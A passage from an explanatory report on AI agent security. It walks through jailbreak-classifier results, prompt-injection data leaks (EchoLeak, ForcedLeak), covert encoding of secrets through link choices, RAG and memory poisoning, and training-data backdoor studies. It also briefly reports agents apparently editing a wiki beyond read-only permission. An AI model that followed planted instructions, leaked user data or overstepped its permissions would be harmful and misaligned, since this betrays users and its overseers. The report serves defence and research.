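|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Version with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three systems that read both the input and the output together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries. At the old rate there would have been about 19, and the chance of 8 or fewer is roughly one in 200, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the underlying models, the questions and the payments to attackers also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from reading the two sides together. Refusal rates fell too, which is encouraging because a stricter classifier would have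 had fewer failures but more refusals.

All of these systems can be broken. Expert attackers outside the paid programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find jailbreaks that worked against the two-stage version across the forbidden questions.

False alarms can also become more common again when the forbidden topics are broader. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced safeguards that cover areas such as cybersecurity and pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. According to AlphaSignal AI's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and none that worked generally. Within about two days of the launch, an outsider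 posted screenshots that appeared to show the model helping with high-risk tasks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports fewer false alarms by September.

### What a checker needs to know

An output is easy to check when someone can write down in advance exactly what must not leave the system, or exactly what the system may do. For example, a filter can search the output for a password, as long as the attacker cannot get the system to encode it, and can check tool calls against a list of permitted actions.

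The swarm experiment shows how much a list of permitted actions can help. By design, the planted text always requested a tool unrelated to the user's task. A rule that allowed only tutoring tools during a tutoring request would have blocked the call to the health app without anyone reading the planted text. The same kind of rule would have stopped every successful attack in the experiment, including those against Gemini 4 Argon. Progent, described earlier, works in a similar way. A real attacker would respond by choosing a tool the task needs, so the rule would also have to cover the details of the call.

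Checking outputs loses much of this advantage when the check depends on a model that reads the attacker's text. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the model twice on the same tool results, once with the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise the results. MELON flags any tool call that appears in both runs, because it probably came from planted text. An automated attacker with no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of test cases, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the run with the user's request. When the attacker had information about how MELON worked, it wrote texts that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

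Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool classifiers that judge whether an answer is harmful, just as they fool classifiers that screen inputs, so the researchers checked their own successful attacks by hand. The exchange classifier is harder to fool than its predecessor, but it is still a model that takes the attacker's text as input.

Other outputs, such as the product summary that leaves out customer complaints, look harmful only when compared with the input. A checker that reads both could detect the omission, much as the exchange classifier detects that a flavouring stands for a chemical. But the checker would have to read everything the assistant read, which takes more computation and exposes it to the same planted text.

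Even that would not catch the doctored invoice, because the payment matches it exactly. Detecting the fraud requires the comparison with the company's own records described earlier.

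## Tools that read can also send data out

A list of permitted actions protects private data only if the developer who writes it knows which actions can send data out. Sending an email can. Opening a web page can too, but it looks harmless because the assistant seems only to receive data. A developer might therefore let an assistant open pages freely and require approval only before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes something.

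Willison, who described the lethal trifecta, thinks the routes by which data can leave are generally the easiest of its three parts to remove. Taking away a send button is easy, but finding every other route is much harder because many tools that fetch information also transmit some.

### What an address carries

To open a web page, a computer sends a request containing the page's address to the server that holds the page. The address can also carry other information. When someone searches a shop's website for "blue kettle", the browser usually adds those words to the end of the address, where the shop's server can read them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so an attacker who runs a website can read whatever an agent puts in the address.

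Suppose the email assistant can read the inbox and open web pages, but its developer has removed the tool for sending mail. A spammer sends an email telling the assistant to fetch a page from the spammer's website and add the user's latest login code to the end of the page's address. If the assistant follows the instruction, the code appears in the spammer's server log, even if the page is blank.

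Images can send data out the same way. An answer that includes an image usually contains only the image's address, and the program that displays the answer downloads the image. An assistant with no web tool can therefore leak data, because the user's mail program makes the request. The user might notice only an image that fails to load.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved that email along with the internal documents. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the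 confidential details. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

Microsoft had three protections that should have prevented this.

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier screened incoming text for injections | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers | It missed one of the formats for writing a link |
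| Images could load only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites |

The classifier failed as supporters of output-side controls would predict. But the other two protections were output-side rules, and they failed too. Persuasive wording had no effect on them, but nobody had anticipated every format and route.

Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. It published the vulnerability on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing images and the overlooked type of link from outside content before Copilot reads it. This restricts Copilot's input, although the data had left through its output.

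A year later, another security firm, Varonis, disclosed a new flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called SearchLeak. A single click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files, The Next Web reported. The attack also got around the list of approved sites by going through Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, according to TechRadar. Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2026.

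### A trusted domain for five dollars

ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's customer-service agents mentioned earlier, also used an image. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions for the agent to look up potential customers' email addresses and end its answer with an image whose web address contained them.

That address used the expired but still trusted domain described earlier, so Salesforce's security rule treated the researchers' server as part of the company. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the domain was on sale for $5.

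According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce introduced a fix on 8 September, and Noma disclosed the flaw publicly on 25 September. Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones. These changes fix this flaw, but the new protection also relies on a list, so it will work only while someone checks that every site on it still belongs to its original owner.

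### Checking the exact address

Lists of trusted sites can also fail because many legitimate websites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. Stricter lists don't solve this, and OpenAI expects them to produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

OpenAI's Safe Url therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built by a program that explores the web without access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. The spammer's address with a fresh login code on the end would not be in the index, so ChatGPT would either tell the agent to try something else or show the user the information it would transmit and ask for confirmation. Safe Url covers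 page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

Some harmless addresses will also fail the check, such as a private link to a shared document or a page published a few minutes ago. OpenAI limits its claim to data that leaks quietly through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or a prompt injection.

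Google's Chrome browser has a similar rule for its own agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that ordinary code restricts the web addresses the model generates to known, public ones. A stricter rule would accept only addresses that the user typed or that appeared on a page. This would stop the agent from adding a login code to an address, but it would also stop it from building the address for an ordinary search on a shop's website. An attacker could still write a page full of ready-made links.

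### Sixteen links and a six-digit code

An assistant's choice among ready-made links can reveal a secret. Suppose the spammer's website has 16 public pages, all in the index. The spam message tells the assistant how to encode the user's login code as a series of pages to open. Every request passes the check because no address contains private data, but the spammer can work out the code from which pages the assistant opened and in what order.

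If an agent chooses k times among n links, its choices can carry up to

k × log₂ n bits

One choice among 16 links carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, which takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits, so five choices are enough, since they carry 20 bits. The table gives the number of choices needed for some longer secrets, with 16 links and with 1,000.

| Secret | Choices among 16 links | Choices among 1,000 links |
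|---|---|---|
| A six-digit code | 5 | 2 |
| A random 16-digit number | 14 | 6 |
| An email of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 4,000 | 1,606 |

Checking addresses therefore defends well against bulk theft but less well against the theft of short secrets. An agent that opened thousands of pages to leak one email would be slow and conspicuous, but one that opened five pages to leak a short secret would look normal.

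The attack can fail even if the arithmetic is right, because the model has to follow the instructions every time and convert the code correctly. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right about 59% of the time. Limiting the model to two visits would also help, but two choices among 16 links still reveal 8 bits, which leaves the spammer with about 3,900 possible codes.

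Eliminating the leak is much harder. Even with only one link, the spammer learns something from whether the assistant opens it. Removing the channel completely requires that the assistant's requests not depend on private data, which is the kind of guarantee that information-flow control tries to provide. Alternatively, the assistant could read stored copies of pages without contacting the original sites, but the copies might be out of date.

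### Sites to read and sites to act on

A browsing agent can also send data by typing it into a form, where a check on addresses may not catch it. Chrome's design therefore limits the agent to two sets of sites for each task, one that it may only read and one where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read a cooking site and fill a basket on a grocer's site. The browser hides all other sites' content from the agent, including adverts embedded in a page.

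A separate component decides which sites a task needs. It does not receive untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. Parker adds that the agent will try to get the user's permission before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes a similarly serious step.

This limits where a hijacked agent can send data, but some routes remain. If a task involves both a private mailbox and a public forum, the agent needs to read one and type in the other, so an attacker could still use a forum post to try to make it publish the mail. A site that the agent may only read also receives a request for every page the agent opens there, so the separate rule about addresses matters. The first version Google released was simpler than the design and kept only the list of sites that the agent could both read and act on.

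### A same-origin policy for agents

Browsers already had a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one web page from reading data from a page with a different origin. An origin consists of the protocol (such as https), the host name and a port number, which identifies a service on that host. For example, the policy stops a script on a shopping site from reading a bank balance in another tab.

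An agent can get around this without breaking the rule for scripts, because it can read the bank's page for the user, keep the text in its context, and later type it into a page on another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas, they showed that one test site could steal data from another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack to work if an injection succeeded. In these browsers, the separation between sites depended on the agent's ability to resist injections. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

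In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such thefts succeed. In each test, an agent first handled private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then did a harmless task, such as replying to a comment, on another site where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. Most of the pages were artificial copies, so no real data was at risk. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

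ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 tests. The researchers also attacked BrowserOS, an open-source browser, with texts that a program had repeatedly revised to make them more effective. The table gives average leak rates for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 across ten kinds of private site.

| Site with the planted text | Handwritten attacks | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 54% | 69% |
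| Discord | 45% | 64% |
| Reddit | 20% | 54% |

These models are older than the ones OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, so current agents may well resist attacks better. But some leaks happened without an attacker. When one site's page was embedded in another's and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything visible and type the summary into a text box, private data passed between the sites every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained an injection.

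Their remedy, SOPGuard, is a form of information-flow control that uses origins as labels. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent writes something new based on that text, such as a summary, the summary gets the same label. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the two and lets the text through without a warning only if

O_text ⊆ {O_page}

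where O_text is the set of origins that the text came from and O_page is the origin of the page. Otherwise, it asks the user. An agent can therefore copy an address from a shop to a message for a friend, as long as the user approves.

SOPGuard cut the leak rate in BrowserOS to zero, with or without planted text. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. By comparison, five programs that scan pages for injections each either missed many hostile pages or raised many false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of hostile pages on any of the five sites but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones.

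SOPGuard loses little usefulness because it tries to label each piece of text with only the sites it came from. Labelling everything with every site the agent has visited would be safer but would cause many unnecessary warnings. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify the sources, and GPT-5.4 did this accurately in tests with up to ten origins. But an attacker can try to fool the model about the labels as well as the task. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks raised the leak rate only slightly, though they acknowledge that stronger ones may be possible. The result also depends on users reading the warnings.

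The test measured data that the agent typed into pages, and the write tools the researchers name are for filling in forms and typing. The test did not cover leaks through the addresses of pages and images. A browser would also need a check like Safe Url.

### Counting the tools that write

An earlier example had an assistant with twenty tools, only four of which seemed dangerous. If the other sixteen include three that open web pages, search the web and display images, the developer has seven to check. That is still manageable, but a developer who sorted the tools by name would have left those three unguarded.

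The same mistake can make an agent appear to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two. An assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches the private inbox and opens web pages has all three of Meta's properties, because it handles untrusted input and private data, and opening a page is also a way to communicate externally. Someone who treats opening a page as merely reading would count only the first two.

Permission prompts can leave similar gaps. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which generally ask for approval before actions they classify as dangerous. In four of them, the researchers could send out data from anywhere on the user's computer without the user's approval.

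An agent can also use a read permission to write without an outsider telling it to. In September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Researchers cited in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) said the company had probably permitted the agents only to read the web.

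A more reliable way to classify a tool is by who receives data when the agent uses it and how much of that data the agent controls.

| Tool | Who receives something | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on the user's computer | Nobody outside | Nothing that leaves |
| Search the web | The search company | The search terms |
| Open any web page | Whoever runs the site | The whole address |
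| Open only pages in a public index | Whoever runs the site | The choice of page |
| Display an image in an answer | Whoever hosts the image | The whole address, unless a rule restricts it |
| Send an email | Any recipient | The whole message |

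## Retrieved documents and stored memory

An assistant with no way to send data out can still mislead its own user. Many assistants look up documents to answer questions, so anyone who can add to those documents can try to change the answers. Some assistants also save notes that they read weeks later.

### How retrieval works

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A developer collects documents in a database, splits long ones into passages, and runs each passage through an encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user asks a question Q, the software encodes it too and gives every passage T a score:

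S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The retriever fetches the k highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, and the model answers from them.

The score depends on what a passage is about, not whether it is true. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attacker can exploit this only if the retriever ranks the planted text among the top k for the target question and the model then bases its answer on that text. These requirements can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very highly but contain no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each requirement.

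PoisonedRAG describes an attack that planted five texts per target question in a database of 2,681,468 others. The system answering from that database gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, even though the attacker could not read the database's other texts and had no access to the retriever or the model.

### From five planted texts to one

The model reads only the top k retrieved passages, so a few planted texts can matter even among 2.7 million. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the retriever in this test fetched five passages, so the five planted texts could fill every slot and leave the model with nothing true to compare them with.

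*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one text per question. The text presents the correct answer as a claim that outdated sources still repeat, and the false answer as the latest finding. Korn tried this attack on 921 questions with GPT-5-mini, which read the attacker's text alongside up to nine genuine passages. In an ordinary RAG system, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system otherwise answered correctly. In a system where the model writes small programs to search and compare a much larger set of passages, the attack succeeded on 24.4%. Both systems were right about 92% of the time without an attack, so the difference came from how they handled conflicting evidence.

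Laboratory databases are simpler than real ones. *Confundo* (2026) notes that researchers often tested earlier attacks on very short documents, and that those attacks fail when software splits documents before indexing them. Its attack is designed to work even after documents are split. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that the risk also depends on the collection's subject matter.

Agents that search repeatedly and write long reports are also vulnerable. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such agents, including Gemini Deep Research, one credible-looking document that supported a false conclusion. On average, 54.7% of the reports endorsed the conclusion, compared with none when the document was absent. Other models consistently classified the documents as misleading when asked to verify them, so a dedicated check could have caught them.

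The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar on live products. Germain published a page on a little-visited personal website about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it as fact, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim as fact. The hoax was easy because no genuine page about the contest existed to contradict it.

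### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Planted text can contain a false claim instead of an instruction to the model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and claims that the common figure of 23 comes from old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

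An input filter that looks for commands would find none in this passage, and an output rule would have nothing to block because the assistant only answers the question. Injected commands can often also be detected because they are in hidden text. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a large measurement of injections on real web pages, which found that most are invisible to human readers. A falsehood can appear in visible text, where a check for hidden text would miss it.

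Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five kinds of planted text, one at a time, on 100 questions from each of three collections. The table gives the average share of questions for which the attacker's answer appeared in the response.

| Planted text | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct, instruction-style injection | 94% | 55% |
| A false claim that presents the truth as outdated | 84% | 79% |
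| A false claim that names the truth and denies it | 69% | 40% |
| A false claim with invented expert sources | 63% | 38% |
| A plain false claim | 54% | 41% |

The instruction lost the most effectiveness on the newer model, as one would expect if developers have trained models to resist injections. The claim that the truth is outdated remained almost as effective. But two of the other false claims also became much less effective, so GPT-5.5 seems to be better at discounting some kinds of evidence as well as at ignoring commands.

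Training can only partly protect a model from what it retrieves. A developer can train a model never to follow instructions from a web page, but training it never to believe one would make it useless for retrieval, which exists to supply facts the model lacks or has wrong.

These percentages may also overstate the harm, because an attack counts as successful whenever the false answer appears in the output, even in "23, although one source gives 24". *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) separates mentioning a false answer from endorsing it, and finds that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best. Zhu and colleagues' 54.7% does not have this problem, because they counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

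### What can catch a false fact

One approach is to look for agreement between sources. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences, though not on GPT-5.5. The table shows how often the "outdated" claim succeeded against each, averaged over the same three collections.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 84% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74% | 82% |
| Remove passages that conflict with the others or with what the model knows | 61% | 72% |
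| Tell the model to be sceptical | 29% | 24% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 18% | 22% |
| Reconcile the passages with what the model knows | 65% | 6% |

Voting did well on both models because a single planted text can influence only one group. It fails when the other groups contain no answer, which may be common. Korn found that only about 1,070 of 3,452 questions in one of these collections had a document marked as containing the answer among their top ten passages. An attacker who can plant several texts can also win the vote.

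Reconciling retrieved passages with the model's knowledge worked extremely well on GPT-5.2 and poorly on GPT-5-mini. Even with a strong model, this method can help only with facts the model learned in training, so it could not catch a false version of a refund policy that a company changed last week.

Defences can introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence, and found that defended systems sometimes gave the attacker's answer when the undefended system had not. Korn tested a system in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and debated the answer. It gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, although Korn's version differed from the original design.

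Agreement among sources is good evidence only if they are independent. When another journalist published a rival hot-dog hoax, the chatbot kept repeating Germain's. Germain attributes this to the several other pages, including a BBC article, that had by then repeated the first story. The system apparently counted the BBC article as support even though it said the story was untrue.

The author's identity is another clue, but the name of a website is a poor substitute for it. Software that trusts all of Wikipedia is trusting whoever last edited each page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) simulated attacks through edited Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The author's identity is more useful inside a company, where software can record which employee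 wrote each passage and answer refund questions only from pages that the refunds team controls. Those pages can still be wrong, but far fewer people can plant a false one.

Citations let users check an answer against its source. Most readers would doubt Germain's victory if the answer linked to Germain's personal website. But Germain told Scientific American that people rarely click on the links in AI answers, and that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the claim. A program could catch such a mismatch by comparing the answer with the page, but it would miss a planted falsehood because the answer would match the page.

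### Documents the asker may not see

Retrieval can also reveal true information to the wrong person, even without an attacker or an injection. Suppose a company's assistant indexes every file, including salary records, and an intern asks what the engineers earn. The retriever ranks passages by subject, so it fetches the salary file, and the model answers accurately.

A check on the answer would have to identify which sentences came from the salary file. This is difficult because the model might reword a figure, average several, or tell the intern that engineers earn twice as much as interns, and a search for exact matches would miss all three.

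It is safer to apply the user's permissions before the search, so that the retriever selects passages only from documents the user may open. The model cannot reveal a file that never enters its context, whatever a user or attacker writes. This is the "no read up" rule from the 1970s, with the assistant limited to the user's clearance.

The order of the steps affects the quality of the answers. The software could instead fetch the top five passages from the whole database and then discard the forbidden ones. That would also keep forbidden passages from the model, but if the intern is allowed to open one file in ten, and permissions are unrelated to ranking, the software would discard all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), leaving the model with no passages to answer from.

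Filtering retrieved documents by the user's permissions has limits. If the permissions in the index are out of date, people can still retrieve files they are no longer allowed to read. If someone has shared a salary file with the whole company by mistake, the filter will let it through. The filter would not have stopped the EchoLeak attack, because the employee was entitled to read the documents that the hostile email caused to leak. Summaries and saved notes need the same restrictions as the files they came from, or people could get restricted information from the assistant's memory.

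### When a note becomes an input

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The agent saves past questions and answers in a memory that all staff share, and recalls the entries whose wording is closest to each new question.

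The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. The attacker adds to a normal question a false claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. Later versions of the message are shorter, so the note stored in memory is brief and plausible. When a colleague asks how long the first patient spent in intensive care, the agent may recall the note and look up the second patient instead.

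An earlier study of this attack reported a success rate above 70% on most of its datasets. Sunil and colleagues found that success depended heavily on what the memory already held and how many notes the agent recalled. The table gives the share of attacks after which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Notes in memory before the attack | Notes recalled per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
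|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine notes | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine notes | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine notes | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six notes concerned the targeted patient, and they crowded out the false ones. The researchers expect a busy hospital's memory to offer even more protection. But an attacker could choose a newly admitted patient whom nobody has asked about. The test also used small, older models and only one pair of patients.

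Companies already try to plant notes in the memory of deployed AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled message that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later when the user asks for a recommendation.

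The companies were real businesses, and some offered health or financial services. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a model that ranks instructions by origin would give it the user's authority. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

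### Checking at storage and at recall

An assistant can check notes when it saves them, when it recalls them, or both. Sunil and colleagues built a defence that does both. At storage, a guard model helps give each candidate note a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct. The software also looks for phrases that redirect one patient to another. It stores only notes with high scores. At recall, it lowers the scores of older notes, drops any that fall below a threshold, and repeats the phrase check.

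The researchers ran 101 attack messages against two versions of the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the defence rejected all 23 candidate notes, including harmless ones, which kept out the attacks but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were attacks. If each attack message produced one candidate, the defence accepted 53% of the attacks and 56% of the harmless notes, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The accepted attacks contained the label "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the researchers had listed as a warning sign.

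The recall check did not help. All 82 notes had a perfect trust score, so a simulated filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. The scoring also relied on a dataset with known correct answers, which a working hospital would not have.

Both checks did poorly, but this doesn't show that checking at recall is pointless, because the recall check mostly reused a judgement made at storage. A better check would use the task, which the agent knows only at recall. The note about the two patients might describe a genuine merger of records. If a clinician asks about one patient and the agent writes a database query for another, a few lines of ordinary code can spot the mismatch and look for an official record of the merger. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such redirects against a trusted database, but before the note becomes permanent.

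If the software checks each note when storing it, it needs to do so only once and can still identify where the text came from. An assistant that was just asked for a summary could ask the user whether to also save a company as a trusted source. If the software doesn't record the note's origin at that point, a later check may be unable to recover it.

Suppose that an assistant would recall a false note 20 times, and that either check catches it 90% of the time.

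| Check | Average number of harmful recalls | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| At storage only | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 1 |
| At each recall only | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1, plus 20 if the note is stored |

The first two have the same average, but a storage check usually prevents all of the harm and occasionally prevents none. Using both is ten times better only if they make different mistakes, and in the Gemini test they made the same ones.

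Labels that record a note's origin, such as those SPA keeps between requests, are one way to make the second check different from the first. But the test of SPA barely covered harm in later requests, and other tests leave the same gap. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that measures attacks that build up across separate sessions.

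## Training data: poisoned inputs, leaked and recycled outputs

Text that a model learned from is much harder to remove than a false note in an assistant's memory, which a user can delete. Training turns the text into small changes across the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, selected datasets and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. An attacker can poison either stage by adding text meant to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

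### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models got proportionally more text.

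Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 of these documents. The attack failed with 100 but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the documents made up a far smaller share of the larger datasets.

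| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

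The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The pretraining experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and the largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the dataset, a step the researchers carried out themselves.

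### Getting text into the dataset

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They worked with stored copies of pages, so they did not post anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text:

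0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting tools.

The filters rejected most of the poisoned pages, but apparently not because of the poison, since pages with their original comments got through only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted false or biased claims.

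### Larger models, other behaviours and later stages

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous behaviour, meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained three models on it, and then used clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer.

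One trigger was a company's name in a folder path, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The table gives the share of prompts for which the agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Company name in a folder path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
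| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived all post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show what happens when the dataset grows with the model. The attack also took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish attack. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

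Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different behaviour, a bias towards one of two rival companies. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias it had learned, while a model more than ten times larger kept under 15%. The results may conflict because ordinary post-training gives a model many chances to correct a general preference but few to correct a response to a specific trigger. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a leading commercial model.

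There is little evidence on models with more than 13 billion parameters. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and contain harmless backdoors that switch the language of the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the released models did not respond reliably to the triggers in early tests, possibly because their developers had included very few examples.

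Attackers may need less data at later stages of training. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks in which 10 poisoned examples biased a model's answers on one chosen task and had almost no effect on other tasks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small amount of poisoned data in reinforcement learning can plant a trigger that switches off a model's safety training. Reinforcement learning on clean data can also make an earlier attack worse. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a poisoned model that seems harmless until this training strengthens its tendency to consult an attacker-controlled server, after which it sends users' queries there.

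### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

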